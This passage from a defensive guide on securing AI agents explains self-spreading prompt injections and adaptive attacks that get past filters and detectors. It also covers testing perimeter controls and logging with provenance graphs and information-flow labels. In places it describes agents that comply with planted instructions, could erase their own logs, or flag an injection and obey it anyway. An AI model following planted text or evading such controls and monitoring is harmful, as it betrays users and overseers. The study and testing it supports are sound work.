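Few operators seem to use even the existing controls. Zhang and colleagues found 50 OpenClaw configurations on GitHub that people had apparently run, and none restricted commands or enabled the sandbox. People who publish their settings may be less careful than others, so the share of all operators who use these controls is uncertain.

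### When agents fail together

An average compliance rate can hide the most dangerous arrangement, in which all the agents run on the same model. Suppose the shop tests many attack wordings and finds average compliance of 8%. Each agent could have an independent 8% chance of complying with any wording, or 8 wordings in 100 could work on every agent and the rest on none.

| Arrangement | Wordings | Compliance | R |
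|---|---|---|---|
| Independent agents | All | 8% | 0.77 |
| One shared model | 8 in 100 | 100% | 9.6 |
| One shared model | 92 in 100 | 0% | 0 |

Every outbreak dies out when the agents are independent, but when they share a model, most attacks fail immediately and a few spread through the whole system. An attacker can get access to the same model and test wordings in private. Trying thirty different wordings would give a 92% chance of finding one that works. The shop should therefore calculate R for the most successful wording it has found, as well as for the average.

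Real systems fall between these extremes. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* reviews 15 academic trading systems, 12 of which run on GPT-4 family models. Agents set up by the same person probably also share a model, settings and skills, and Tran (2026), in *Lessons from Moltbook*, puts the average on Moltbook at about 88 agents per person.

Using several models lowers R, but the shop would need many of them. If a wording works on every agent with one model and on no others, it would take ten models in equal shares to bring R below 1, since 12 ÷ 10 × 0.8 = 0.96. That calculation assumes the models share no weaknesses, but *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* cites work that found correlated errors across more than 350 language models. The paper recommends limits outside the model as well as a mix of models.

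Evidence on whether injections transfer between models is mixed. *AgentWorm* used fixed templates on five models from different developers, and every route worked on every model at least 31% of the time. But Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) reports that one technique fooled GPT-5.1 more than 95% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had trained against this kind of attack, less than 10%. The test did not measure whether fooled agents passed the text on. If they all did, R with 12 contacts would be above 9 for the older model and below 1 for the newer one, so averaging the two rates would give a wrong estimate for both.

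Måløy's original wording stopped working after Microsoft updated Copilot in April 2026, but a reworded version got through. In July, Microsoft moved Copilot for Word to a newer model, GPT-5.5, and he got past that fix within a day. An attack's exact wording may therefore transfer less well than the method behind it. An operator who tests a new model only with old attack texts will probably underestimate how readily it will comply with an attack.

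### Laboratory results and events in the wild

According to CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026), GPT-Red, a model that OpenAI trains to attack its other models, discovered self-copying prompt injections in June 2026. In the simplest case, hidden text in an email led an assistant to quote the whole email in its reply, which would carry the instruction to the recipient. Other examples spread through files and Slack messages. The vulnerable models were GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5. Cross (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*, dates the disclosure to 25 September and says that OpenAI saw no effects outside simulated tool calls. OpenAI now trains its models against such attacks.

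Måløy's demonstration is closer to everyday use because it worked in a commercial product. Joos (2026) reports in *A security researcher built a self-spreading worm that hides inside Word docs* that Microsoft confirmed the behaviour, and that Måløy published his findings after 144 days without a fix but withheld the text of the attack. The worm was still a researcher's test, and it spreads only as fast as people use Copilot to draft new documents from infected ones.

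Help Net Security's *Autonomous AI-driven worm can reason its way through corporate networks* (2026) describes a different threat, a worm that uses a language model to break into ordinary computers through known flaws. In 15 runs of a week each on an isolated network of 33 machines, it spread to an average of 20.4 machines. It doesn't need to persuade an agent, so the compliance rate doesn't affect its spread, and fixing the flaws is the more direct defence.

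The best-documented hostile messages between agents outside a laboratory come from Moltbook. Tran cites an assessment that counted 506 injection attempts in the site's first 72 hours, most of them from a single actor. According to SecurityWeek's *Security Analysis of Moltbook Agent Network*, the security company Permiso found agents telling others to delete their accounts, promoting cryptocurrency schemes, claiming false authority and spreading text meant to defeat safety training. Neither account includes the number of agents that obeyed or repeated a post, so nobody can calculate R from them. Researchers also found malicious skills on ClawHub, OpenClaw's marketplace, but a malicious skill isn't a worm unless the agents that install it pass it on.

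The July intrusion at Hugging Face did spread from agent to agent in a real system, but no planted instruction copied itself.

None of these incidents is a confirmed case of an injection spreading by itself among agents in ordinary use, and OpenAI says it has no sign of one. But such spread could go unnoticed, because a reply that quotes an earlier email looks normal and few operators would investigate it.

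## Testing what filters and perimeter controls catch

Organisations that deploy agents usually already have filters, logins, permission checks, sandboxes and firewalls. Any of these might stop an attack or limit its damage, but a good score against a list of old attacks is weak evidence that a control will stop an attacker who is specifically trying to get past it. Operators have to know what each control can observe, and then test it against an attacker who adapts.

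### Why pattern-based detection fails

Suppose the imaginary shop filters incoming emails for planted instructions before the support agent reads them. An attacker can word the same instruction in endless ways. Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched the web for injections in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, using a list of 3,963 phrases built by swapping the verbs, targets and other parts of known ones. They warn that their search may still miss instructions that are implicit, disguised or in another language. A trained classifier can recognise wordings that nobody has listed, but some attacks contain no suspicious wording. "Please send the refund to my new card" may come from a thief or an honest customer, and a filter that checks only the email has to treat both the same way.

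An attacker whose email produces no refund can also reword it and send it again with almost no effort, while the filter stays the same until somebody updates it.

The attack is no easier to detect after the email has passed the filter. The hijacked agent uses the shop's valid key, so its request may look like any other refund except for the recipient.

### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Developers usually test a defence with fixed attacks written before the defence existed. An adaptive attacker observes how the defence responds and revises the attack. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches on 12 published defences. Developers had reported near-zero attack success for most of these defences in the original tests, but adaptive attacks got past most of the 12 more than 90% of the time.

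Two of the 12 target jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get round a model's rules. The table shows eight of the others.

| Defence | Method | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the trusted text | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model to resist injections | 96% |
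| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Separate detectors | Above 90% each |
| PIGuard | Separate detector | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the agent twice and compares its tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

Fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against the first two, and 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign.

The researchers used automated search, attacker models that learned from their failures, and a contest with more than 500 human participants. On a subset of the tasks, the automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while the participants collectively succeeded in all of them. An operator who tests only with an automated tool will therefore miss attacks that a person would find.

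These figures show whether a determined attacker can get past the defences, not how often attacks on the shop would succeed. The researchers assumed plenty of computing power and gave the search each detector's confidence score, which a stranger emailing the shop would never see. They tested the defences on different tasks, so the table doesn't rank them. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful because they are easy to install and block some unsophisticated attacks. Stacking several detectors did not solve the problem.

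### Results from 2026

Newer models resist old attacks much better than older models do. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) reports that fewer than 1% of attacks reused from a public contest for human attackers succeeded against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. In a stronger test, the researchers had 16 attacking agents try, in each of 100 simulated tasks, to make the target call an unrelated tool with exactly the right details. The agents shared notes and had up to 320 tries between them.

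The calls were mostly harmless, such as recording somebody's blood pressure, so a model could not pass just by recognising and refusing harmful requests. It had to ignore the planted instruction because of where it came from. The table shows the percentage of tasks in which each model resisted the strongest attacker.

| Target model | After 150 tries | After all tries |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87 | 66 |
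| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 10 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 31 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 3 | 1 |
| Kimi K3 | 5 | 1 |
| GLM-5.3 | 1 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1 | 1 |

The result depends heavily on the attacker. When Gemini 3.6 Flash ran the attack, it failed to break Gemini 4 Argon in any task within 150 tries. A tester who used only that attacker might have declared Gemini 4 Argon safe.

Kurakin and colleagues switched off Google's defences outside the model, so a finished product may do better than the results in the table. In their smaller test on a different set of tasks, with those defences on, attackers succeeded against Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 tasks within 25 tries per task.

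Other tests from 2026 also found that adaptive attacks succeeded more often than fixed ones, though the gap was not always as large as in 2025. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) averaged the success rates of the most successful attack on each of several defences. On one small model, the average was 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), attacks on a defence that shows the agent examples of refusals succeeded in 36.9% of cases when fixed and 69.8% when adaptive.

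The first of these studies also tested PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign, and adaptive attacks succeeded at most 50% of the time. In the 2025 study, the same three defences failed in 71% to 96% of cases. The studies used different models and attack methods, so their results do not contradict each other. An adaptive attack's success rate is best read as a minimum, since a better attacker might succeed more often.

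### Two calculations for a filter

Suppose the shop's agents make a million tool calls in a month, of which 10 are malicious. A detector catches 90% of the malicious calls and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. It raises 9 correct alerts and 999,990 × 0.01 ≈ 10,000 false ones, so about one alert in 1,100 is correct. Reading them all at two minutes each would take about 330 hours.

Raising the detection rate to 100% would add one correct alert. Reducing the false-positive rate would help far more, but the rate would have to fall to about 9 in a million before half the alerts were real.

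The web search by Khodayari and colleagues came close to that rate. Their phrases matched 20,350 of 1.2 billion pages, and manual review confirmed injections on 9,676 of the matching pages. That is about 9 false matches per million pages searched, but more than half of the matches were false. Many false matches come from tutorials and articles about prompt injection.

The other calculation concerns repeated attempts. If a filter stops 95% of attempts and each attempt is independent, the probability that at least one of 50 gets through is

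1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 0.92.

The filter would have to stop about 99.8% of attempts to keep that probability below 10%. A stricter filter usually flags more honest emails, which would make the first problem worse. The roughly 47 blocked attempts are useful evidence of an attack, but a filter that judges each email separately won't connect them.

Real attempts are not independent. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* cites Anthropic's figures for an older model, Claude Opus 4.5, working as a coding agent. An adaptive attacker succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, the success rate would have been 38% with ten and 99% with a hundred. Some targets were evidently much harder than others, so the formula overstates how often repeated attempts succeed against the harder ones.

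The formula can also underestimate how often attackers succeed over many attempts. In the Google DeepMind test, attackers broke Gemini 4 Argon in 13% of tasks within 150 tries. If the chance of success per try had stayed constant, that figure would have risen to about 26% after 320 tries, but it reached 34%, probably because the attackers learned from their failures. An operator should therefore measure success over a realistic number of attempts instead of calculating it from the success rate for a single attempt.

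### Controls that don't need to recognise an attack

Some controls restrict what an agent can do without judging whether text is malicious. Default-deny egress control blocks every outgoing connection except those to listed destinations. A sandbox limits which files and programs the agent can reach. A per-call permission check compares each tool call with a rule, such as "refund only the card that paid for the order". The best argument for perimeter defences is that rewording an email doesn't help an attacker get past a rule that doesn't depend on the email.

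Testers at NVIDIA found that many agents lacked such controls. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* summarises six months of assessments by the company's AI Red Team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses. When the team managed to exploit an agent, it typically found the same four failures:

- The agent accepted requests from people who should not have had access. Several agents held one person's credentials but answered anyone on the internal network.
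- The agent's tools allowed it to run arbitrary code.
- Nothing restricted outgoing connections.
- The agent could read secrets in plain text.

The most common safeguard the team found was a written instruction telling the model to avoid risky behaviour, sometimes with a second model reviewing inputs or outputs. The team reliably defeated both. Lists of approved commands also gave limited protection, because ordinary development work includes installing packages and running tests, and either can run code an attacker has planted.

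Two controls made the team's work noticeably harder. Agents that ignored unauthorised users were "significantly harder to test". Strict egress control stopped the team from opening its own connection to the agent's machine, so it had to do everything by talking to the agent. That was slower and less reliable, partly because agents began refusing requests and the testers had to restart their sessions. The team could get round the model's refusals, but they still slowed its work when it had no direct connection.

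NVIDIA recommends giving an agent the same permissions as its user, letting it write only to a folder from which nothing can run, and keeping long-lived secrets out of its reach. NVIDIA doesn't say how many agents it tested or how often each control worked, and it names its own product, OpenShell, as a suitable sandbox.

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* tested Progent, a permission-checking system, on a small open-weight model. Progent checks the name and details of each tool call against a set of rules. By default, a language model writes and updates those rules, so the adaptive attack was designed to make that model permit a harmful call. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded, followed by the percentage of ordinary tasks the agent completed while under attack.

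| Application | No defence | Progent, fixed attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0 / 31.9 | 1.9 / 31.9 | 3.7 / 31.0 |
| Slack | 58.3 / 47.5 | 10.8 / 20.8 | 4.2 / 19.2 |
| Office work | 0.0 / 56.3 | 0.0 / 28.5 | 0.0 / 27.1 |
| Average | 25.8 / 45.2 | 4.2 / 27.1 | 2.6 / 25.8 |

In banking, Progent stopped most attacks without reducing the number of tasks completed. In office work, the agent ignored every planted instruction even without a defence, so Progent had no attacks to stop, but the agent completed half as many tasks with it. The defended agent also made about 15 times as many calls to a language model per task. An operator would do better to apply such checks only to the tools that can do harm.

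Surprisingly, the adaptive attack did worse than the fixed one. The researchers suspect that disguising the instruction as harmless also made the agent less likely to follow it. They tried one handwritten attack on one weak model, and did not test an attack that uses only permitted calls, which is the obvious way around a permission check. The work has not yet been peer-reviewed, and the researchers belong to a company that sells agent security tools. They describe the result as consistent with permission checks being harder to beat than detectors, but not as proof.

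In *The Cognitive Firewall*, Lan and Kaul (2026) combined both approaches in a prototype for browser agents. A local filter that looks for hidden text missed 86.9% of attacks that rely on persuasive wording. The full system added two more layers. A language model checks for manipulation, and a fixed rule blocks requests to unlisted destinations and, during read-only tasks, any request that would change something. With all three layers, less than 1% of attacks succeeded. Lan and Kaul tested their own design on 1,000 samples, so the result is encouraging but needs an independent check.

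### What leaves through an allowed destination

Egress controls check where data goes but usually not what it contains. When NVIDIA's testers were blocked from opening outside connections, they gradually persuaded agents to reveal secrets in the chat, which had to stay open because people used it to give the agents work. OpenAI's package store and Claude Cowork's connection to Anthropic were similar permitted routes.

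The shop can't avoid this problem by shortening its list of allowed destinations, because its support agent has to send email and a reply to one customer can contain another customer's record. The mail server provides the external communication in what Willison calls the lethal trifecta, and an egress rule that allows traffic to that server lets through both the proper reply and the leak.

The shop can set a narrower rule that lets the agent reply only to the address on the order. This stops the agent from mailing records to an arbitrary stranger, but an attacker who places a real order becomes an allowed recipient. To keep that attacker from getting other customers' records, the shop also has to check whose data the reply contains, which is the purpose of information-flow control.

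### A test for each control

An assessor can test the controls one at a time in a copy of the system, using fake records and a harmless attack goal, such as a one-penny refund to a test account. Each test starts from the data the control receives, because a control can't catch an attack that leaves no evidence in that data.

| Control | What it observes | Attack that leaves evidence there | Adaptive test | Result to state |
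|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input filter | Text before the agent reads it | Known phrases, hidden text | Tester rewords after each failure | Goals reached within a set number of tries; honest messages flagged |
| Login to the agent | Who sends a request | An unauthorised person using the agent | Tester tries outside accounts, then plants text that an authorised user will ask the agent to read | Accounts wrongly admitted; whether planted text bypasses the login |
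| Permission check | Tool name and details | A call that the rules forbid | Tester pursues the goal using only permitted calls | Goals still reachable; ordinary tasks lost |
| Sandbox | Files and programs the agent uses | An attempt to reach something outside | Tester takes full control inside and tries to get out | Which files and systems the tester reached |
| Egress control | Destination of each connection | A connection to an unlisted address | Tester tries to send out a marked fake secret through every allowed destination | Destinations that carried the secret |
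| Alerts on tool calls | Calls the agent has made | Unusual amounts or volumes | Tester keeps harmful calls within normal ranges | Harmful calls flagged; false alerts per million |

The assessor first runs the attack with the control switched off. If the attack still fails, as it did on the office tasks in the Progent test, the results can't show whether the control works.

Testers need to know how a filter works and have a stated number of tries at getting past it. *RATION* (2026) allowed up to 200 runs per task when testing its own access control system. It cautions that its adaptive attacks targeted only that system, so the other defences in the comparison may look safer than they are. An operator choosing between two products should put the same effort into attacking each.

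To test permission checks, sandboxes and egress control, a tester can replace the model with a script that makes the harmful calls directly, as if an attacker already had full control. If the control blocks those calls, no wording of a planted instruction will get them through. This method also avoids the doubt about the Progent result, where the low number could have come from a weak attack. Any part of the control that itself relies on a model, such as Progent's rule writer, still needs a tester who tries different wordings.

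The assessor also has to plant text everywhere the agent reads, which in the shop includes order comments and staff notes as well as email. *PI-Hunter* (He, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool from Google that automates much of this search. The tool lists an agent's tools and sources, then writes ordinary user requests that lead the agent to read each of them. When planted text gets in, it records the source and the route, temporarily blocks that route and looks for others. The developers report that it still found injections when agents used the defences Spotlighting, MELON or PIGuard.

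A filter's test result should include which injections were tested and how many tries the testers had, which "Our filter blocks 99% of injections" leaves out. A useful statement for the shop might be: "On 1 October, testers who knew how the filter worked reached 3 of 20 goals within 200 tries each, and the filter flagged 40 of 10,000 honest emails." The shop should also name the model, since a model update can change the result.

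If an adaptive attack succeeds less often than a fixed one, the assessor should report the higher success rate, because a real attacker can use either. For Progent, taking the higher rate in each application gives an average of 4.8%, compared with 2.6% for the adaptive attack alone. Lan and Kaul also found a lower rate under adaptive attack (0.67%) than under fixed attack (0.88%), so 0.88% is the safer figure to quote.

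A test with no successful attacks needs the most careful wording. *RAISED* (2026) ran an automated attacker against several defences. In most set-ups the attacker never succeeded, so it had nothing to learn from. The paper says that such a failure "is not evidence of adaptive robustness" and limits its claims to fixed attacks. Even for a fixed kind of attack, 300 independent attempts without a success show only that the true success rate is probably below 1%. At a 1% success rate, an attacker who made 50 attempts would still have a 39% chance of succeeding at least once.

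The shop also has to repeat the tests, even when it hasn't changed a filter. Adam Gavish of Google's AI security team writes in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (2026) that injection is not a problem that can be solved once.

### How common injections are on the web

Many known attacks are researchers' demonstrations, so an operator might reasonably ask whether this testing is worth the effort. In April 2026, Google published a study based on Common Crawl, a public archive that adds 2 to 3 billion web pages each month. Google searched for known injection phrases, used Gemini to judge the intent of each match, and had people review the results. Most initial matches were harmless text, such as research papers and articles about injection.

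Many of the real injections were pranks, attempts to promote a business in AI answers, or instructions meant to keep AI agents off a site. Google found a small number meant to steal data and some meant to make agents delete the user's files. It considered these crude and thought individual site owners had written most of them as experiments or pranks. It found no sign that attackers were using advanced published methods at scale.

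The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gives no count, so the increase could come from a small number of pages. The study by Khodayari and colleagues suggests this could easily happen. All the confirmed injections in their main sample, also from Common Crawl, came from just 285 hosts, and one common template appeared on 1,463 pages but only two hosts.

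Their count works out to about 8 pages with an injection in every million. Many of these injections were not meant to attack users. Across all their sources, about 4,000 of the 15,387 injections were meant to protect a site's content from AI systems, and about 3,000 were meant to identify AI visitors.

The researchers also tested whether 13 models would follow 100 of these injections when asked to summarise the page. Closed-source models followed them in 0.6% of trials and small models in 4.2%. An agent that read a million random pages would meet about eight injections and, at these rates, probably follow none. In six trials, a model pointed out the injection and followed it anyway, so a warning in an agent's output doesn't show that the agent resisted the injection.

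Other findings suggest more serious intent. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) reports that the security company Forcepoint found a page with complete instructions for a PayPal payment, written for agents that can spend money. Forcepoint saw the same templates on several sites, which it took as a sign of organised tooling, though neither it nor Google found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign. Mascellino's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (July 2026) reports that another security company, Zscaler, found sites with hidden text meant to manipulate agents into making cryptocurrency payments. Both companies sell protection against such threats, and finding these pages does not show that any agent made a payment.

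On this evidence, most injections on the public web are still crude, and even a simple filter will catch many of them. Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates accounted for 95% of cases and that most of the text was invisible to human visitors, which a filter can check for. But these studies cover only openly accessible pages, not private email or shared documents, and Google also left out most social media. The shop's agent reads the shop's inbox, so an attacker can write to it directly and try again after each failure. The low rate on the web is therefore a poor guide to the shop's risk, which depends mainly on whether someone decides to target it.

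## Recording agent activity and tracing data through it

Most of the controls tested so far check one event at a time and don't record how it connects to later events. An investigator tracing how an email led to a payment needs a record that links the two, like the one Hugging Face pieced together after the July intrusion. Software can also use such records to block tool calls, based on where their contents came from, while an agent is working.

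### What to record

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 71 works on tracking what agents do. It uses "trace" for the recorded items, such as instructions, tool results and messages, and "provenance" for a record that also shows how those items relate. A shop that logs every email and payment has a trace, but it can't tell which email led to which payment unless the entries share identifiers.

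| Record | Example from the shop | What an investigator can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible user and agent | The customer or employee behind the task; the agent's own ID and model version | Who asked, and which agent acted |
| Inputs and their source | Email 881, from an outside address | Where an instruction could have come from |
| Memory reads and writes | A note saved on Monday and recalled on Tuesday | Whether an earlier session played a part |
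| Tool calls, with arguments and results | A refund of €40 on order 4417, and the payment service's answer | What the agent tried and what happened |
| Credential used | The token's ID, never the token itself | What else the same access could have reached |
| Messages to other agents | Task 52, sent to the mailing agent | Where a compromise could have spread |
| Operating-system effects | Programs started, files opened, connections made | Whether a tool did something it didn't report |

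Each entry also needs a time and a session number. The first row is worthless if agents share a credential, as OpenAI's did.

The log should also record blocked calls and calls that got no answer. *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats an unanswered call as one that may have taken effect, because a payment can go through even when the confirmation is lost.

### Application logs and kernel logs

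The harness writes most of these records to the application log. The records of operating-system effects come from the kernel, the core of the operating system. A program must send a request to the kernel to open a file, start another program or send data, and a kernel log records those requests. When an agent uses a skill like the malicious weather skill described earlier, the application log may show only an ordinary tool call, but the kernel log will show the access to the credential file.

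In *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, King, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much the application log and the kernel log each help detectors. They ran a Claude agent in 4,047 sessions, each in its own container, and kept both logs for every session. Some sessions were harmless. In others, they tampered with a tool, planted instructions in a file, web page or memory, or hid a harmful request in the user's prompt. They then gave ten detectors the application log, the kernel log or both.

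Each score below is the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen attacked session as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless one, averaged over the ten detectors. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Attack | Application log | Kernel log | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool secretly copies credentials into a log file | 0.59 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Attack poisons the audit log | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Tool reads credentials directly | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
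| Planted references in material the agent retrieves | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.93 |
| Manipulation of the agent's preferences | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.83 |

The secret copying never appears in the agent's conversation, so the application log hardly helps detect it. Planted references change only the text the agent reads and writes, which leaves no distinctive pattern in the kernel log. Adding the kernel log improved the average score for all 12 kinds of attack in the study. The audit-log result is based on only 11 attacked sessions.

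These detectors had trained on the same kinds of attack they were tested on. When King and colleagues held back a family of attacks from training, XGBoost, a standard machine-learning detector, scored 0.75 with the kernel log and 0.85 with both. A small language model trained on the kernel log alone scored highest, at 0.92. Falco, a widely used set of ready-made rules for server software, scored 0.57, barely better than guessing.

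The study can't show how often an attack escapes both logs. King and colleagues counted a session as malicious only if one of the logs contained evidence of the attack's effect, so an attack that left no such evidence was either counted as harmless or left out of the scoring. A score of 0.92 also doesn't mean the alerts would be manageable, because attacked sessions are much rarer in a real shop than in this collection.

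A detector can also learn patterns specific to one agent program instead of the signs of an attack. In a further test with a different model and harness, one detector's score fell to 0.66. It had relied on counting temporary files, which the Claude program always creates and the other harness often doesn't. XGBoost scored 0.84 in the same test.

An operator who wants kernel logs should run each session in a separate container, because otherwise it is hard to tell which agent caused an event. King and colleagues tested this with 30 sessions, run three at a time, and found no event in the wrong log. Their method doesn't yet cover agents built into desktop applications or agents that share a machine without separate containers.

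### A provenance graph from five log lines

A provenance graph is a diagram in which points represent things such as agents, files and programs, and arrows represent recorded events between them. It shows where data may have gone in one particular run, unlike the access map drawn before deployment, which shows where data could go.

Suppose the shop's logs contain these five lines:

| Line | Time | Log | Event |
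|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:02:01 | Application | Support agent reads email 881, from an outside address |
| 2 | 10:02:04 | Application | Support agent reads customer record 4417 |
| 3 | 10:02:07 | Application | Support agent sends task 52 to the mailing agent |
| 4 | 10:02:09 | Both | Mailing agent starts process 310 |
| 5 | 10:02:10 | Kernel | Process 310 sends data to an outside address |

Each line becomes one arrow, pointing the way information could have travelled:

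```
email 881 ────┐
              ├─► support agent ─► mailing agent ─► process 310 ─► outside address
record 4417 ──┘
```

An investigator starts at the outside address and follows the arrows backwards to a customer record and an email from a stranger. This shows which customer may need a warning and which email to read first. Line 4 connects the kernel log, which shows an unidentified program sending data, to the application log, which shows an agent receiving a task. Without that line, the investigator couldn't link the two events.

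The times matter as well. If the support agent read another email at 10:05, that email can't have influenced a message sent at 10:02, even though an arrow connects it to the same agent.

The graph shows that email 881 could have influenced the message, but the support agent may have ignored the email. Even if the email was an influence, it may not have justified the message. Wang and colleagues point out that a false memory can cause an action without giving a good reason for it.

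*Cross-Layer Semantic Flow Reconstruction for Attack Detection in Agentic Systems* (Cai, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presents AScope, a tool that automates this work. AScope joins application and kernel events into a Cross-Layer Semantic Graph. A language model marks sensitive items such as credentials, and a formula ranks each chain of events by the items involved, the type of operation and the destination. A second model then checks whether the actions in the top-ranked chains fit the user's request, whether sensitive data went to an untrusted destination, and whether anything gained privileges it shouldn't have.

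In one example, an outside email leads a planning agent to have a second agent fetch staff addresses from a database and a third agent send messages to those addresses. Each step looks legitimate on its own.

The researchers built ten such scenarios with both kinds of log and marked the malicious parts by hand. AScope found 55 of the 72 malicious points, with 2 false alarms, but only 13 of the 23 complete attack paths, with 3 false alarms. Its F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, was 85.3% for points and 66.7% for paths. When the same model was given the raw logs without a graph, the F1 score for points fell to 21.9%.

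AScope did less well on 645 recorded runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in simulated banking, travel, messaging and office tasks. These runs had application logs but no kernel events. AScope caught 284 of the 288 successful attacks but also flagged 22.7% of the runs in which the attack failed. A simpler tool, AlignmentCheck, caught the same number of attacks and flagged only 9.8% of the runs in which the attack failed. These results suggest that a graph adds little without kernel events. The test on scenarios with both kinds of log is encouraging, but it covered only ten scenarios, all written by the tool's developers.

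Its ranking formula also gives earlier events less weight, so an attacker who waits days between steps might lower the rank of the whole chain.

Building the graph took under 20 milliseconds for a scenario of about 2,000 log entries. The model calls took between 50 seconds and just over three minutes, depending on the model. A large operator would therefore probably build a graph for every session and use a model to judge only some of them.

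### Storage, privacy and secrets in the logs

King and colleagues recorded about 3,500 kernel events per session. At 10,000 sessions a day, the shop would store 35 million entries daily, or about 7 gigabytes at 200 bytes each. Storing that is cheap, but searching it is slow unless the entries share identifiers. The shop could delete kernel entries after a few weeks and keep the much smaller application log longer, but it would then lose the operating-system evidence for any attack that lay dormant in an agent's memory for longer than that.

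Protecting privacy in logs is harder than handling their volume. A complete application log contains customers' emails and records, and often has looser access rules than the original database. Cai, Wei and colleagues advise operators to collect only what they need and to restrict who can read the logs.

Logs also collect secrets. The kernel logs in King and colleagues' study include complete command lines, so a tool that passes a key in a command, as some marketplace skills do, leaves a copy of the key in the log. The logging software should remove anything that looks like a secret before writing an entry, because deleting the secret later won't remove it from backups. The software will miss some secrets, so the operator should treat the log store as sensitive data on the access map.

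Removing text from the log makes tracing harder. The shop could replace each email in the log with a fingerprint, a short code computed from the text with a secret key. Identical texts would have the same fingerprint, so an investigator could still follow an exact copy from one agent to another. But agents usually rewrite what they pass on, and changing one word changes the fingerprint. A reasonable compromise is to keep the full text in a separate encrypted store, delete it sooner than the rest of the log, and let fewer people open it.

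An agent with permission to edit its own log could erase evidence of what it did, whether or not anyone had hijacked it. Wang and colleagues found that the works they reviewed seldom report tamper-evident logs, in which later changes can be detected. One way to make such a log is to include in each entry a fingerprint of the previous one, so that an altered entry no longer matches the fingerprint stored after it. The shop should also send entries promptly to a machine that the agent can't reach. Anyone who uses an agent to read the logs has to treat them as untrusted input, since they contain whatever strangers wrote to the shop.

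### Labels for trust and secrecy

Information-flow control uses provenance to decide whether an action may go ahead. Computer scientists developed it for ordinary programs in the 1970s. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes the two kinds of label that agent developers usually borrow from that work. For the shop, the method would run as follows:

1. Software outside the model labels each item as it reaches the agent. The trust label marks the shop's instructions as trusted and a stranger's email as untrusted. The secrecy label marks the returns policy as public and a customer record as secret.
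2. When the agent mixes items, the result gets the stricter label of each kind. A summary of a public policy and a secret record is secret. A note based on trusted instructions and an untrusted email is untrusted.
3. Before a tool call runs, the software compares its labels with a rule, such as "send no secret data to an outside address".
4. If the call breaks the rule, the software refuses to run it.

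The label "secret" is too blunt for a support agent's data, because the agent has to tell customers about their own orders. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes a finer label that lists who may read an item. When an agent combines items, only people who appear on every item's list may read the result.

### An email, a database and an outbox

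Suppose Max emails the shop about order 4417, which belongs to Ana. He may have mistyped the number or planted an instruction to look up her order. The agent starts with only the shop's instructions in its context window.

| Step | What the agent does | Trust label | Who may read the context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Has only the shop's instructions | Trusted | Anyone |
| 1 | Reads Max's email | Untrusted | Max, shop staff |
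| 2 | Reads the database record for order 4417 | Untrusted | Shop staff |
| 3 | Tries to send Max a reply | Untrusted | Shop staff, so the software blocks the reply |

At step 2, the software compares the lists of who may read the email and who may read the record. Max and the staff may read the email, and Ana and the staff may read the record, so only the staff may read both. The reply inherits that label, and because the label doesn't include Max, the reply doesn't reach the outbox.

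If Max had asked about his own order, his name would have been on both lists and the reply would have gone through. An egress control would have let both replies through. The label check can distinguish them, but if the database lists the wrong owner for a record, the label will be wrong and the software will enforce the wrong rule.

This example uses only the secrecy label. The trust label is harder to use because every refund starts with a customer's email, so the shop can't require a trusted context for refunds. A workable rule would apply to each detail of the payment separately. The email could prompt a refund, but the card number and maximum amount would have to come from the shop's own order record.

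### Why the labels spread

The software blocks the reply to Max even if the reply is only "Thanks, we're looking into it." Anything in a language model's context window can influence its output, and the software can't tell which words came from which input, so it cautiously assumes that every input influenced every word.

Under that assumption, labels only get stricter as a session goes on. If the agent answers 20 customers in one session, only the staff may read anything it writes once it has read the second customer's record, so it can't reply to any of the customers. Researchers call this label creep. The shop can avoid it by starting a new session for every email, but that won't work for an agent that has to combine many people's data in one report.

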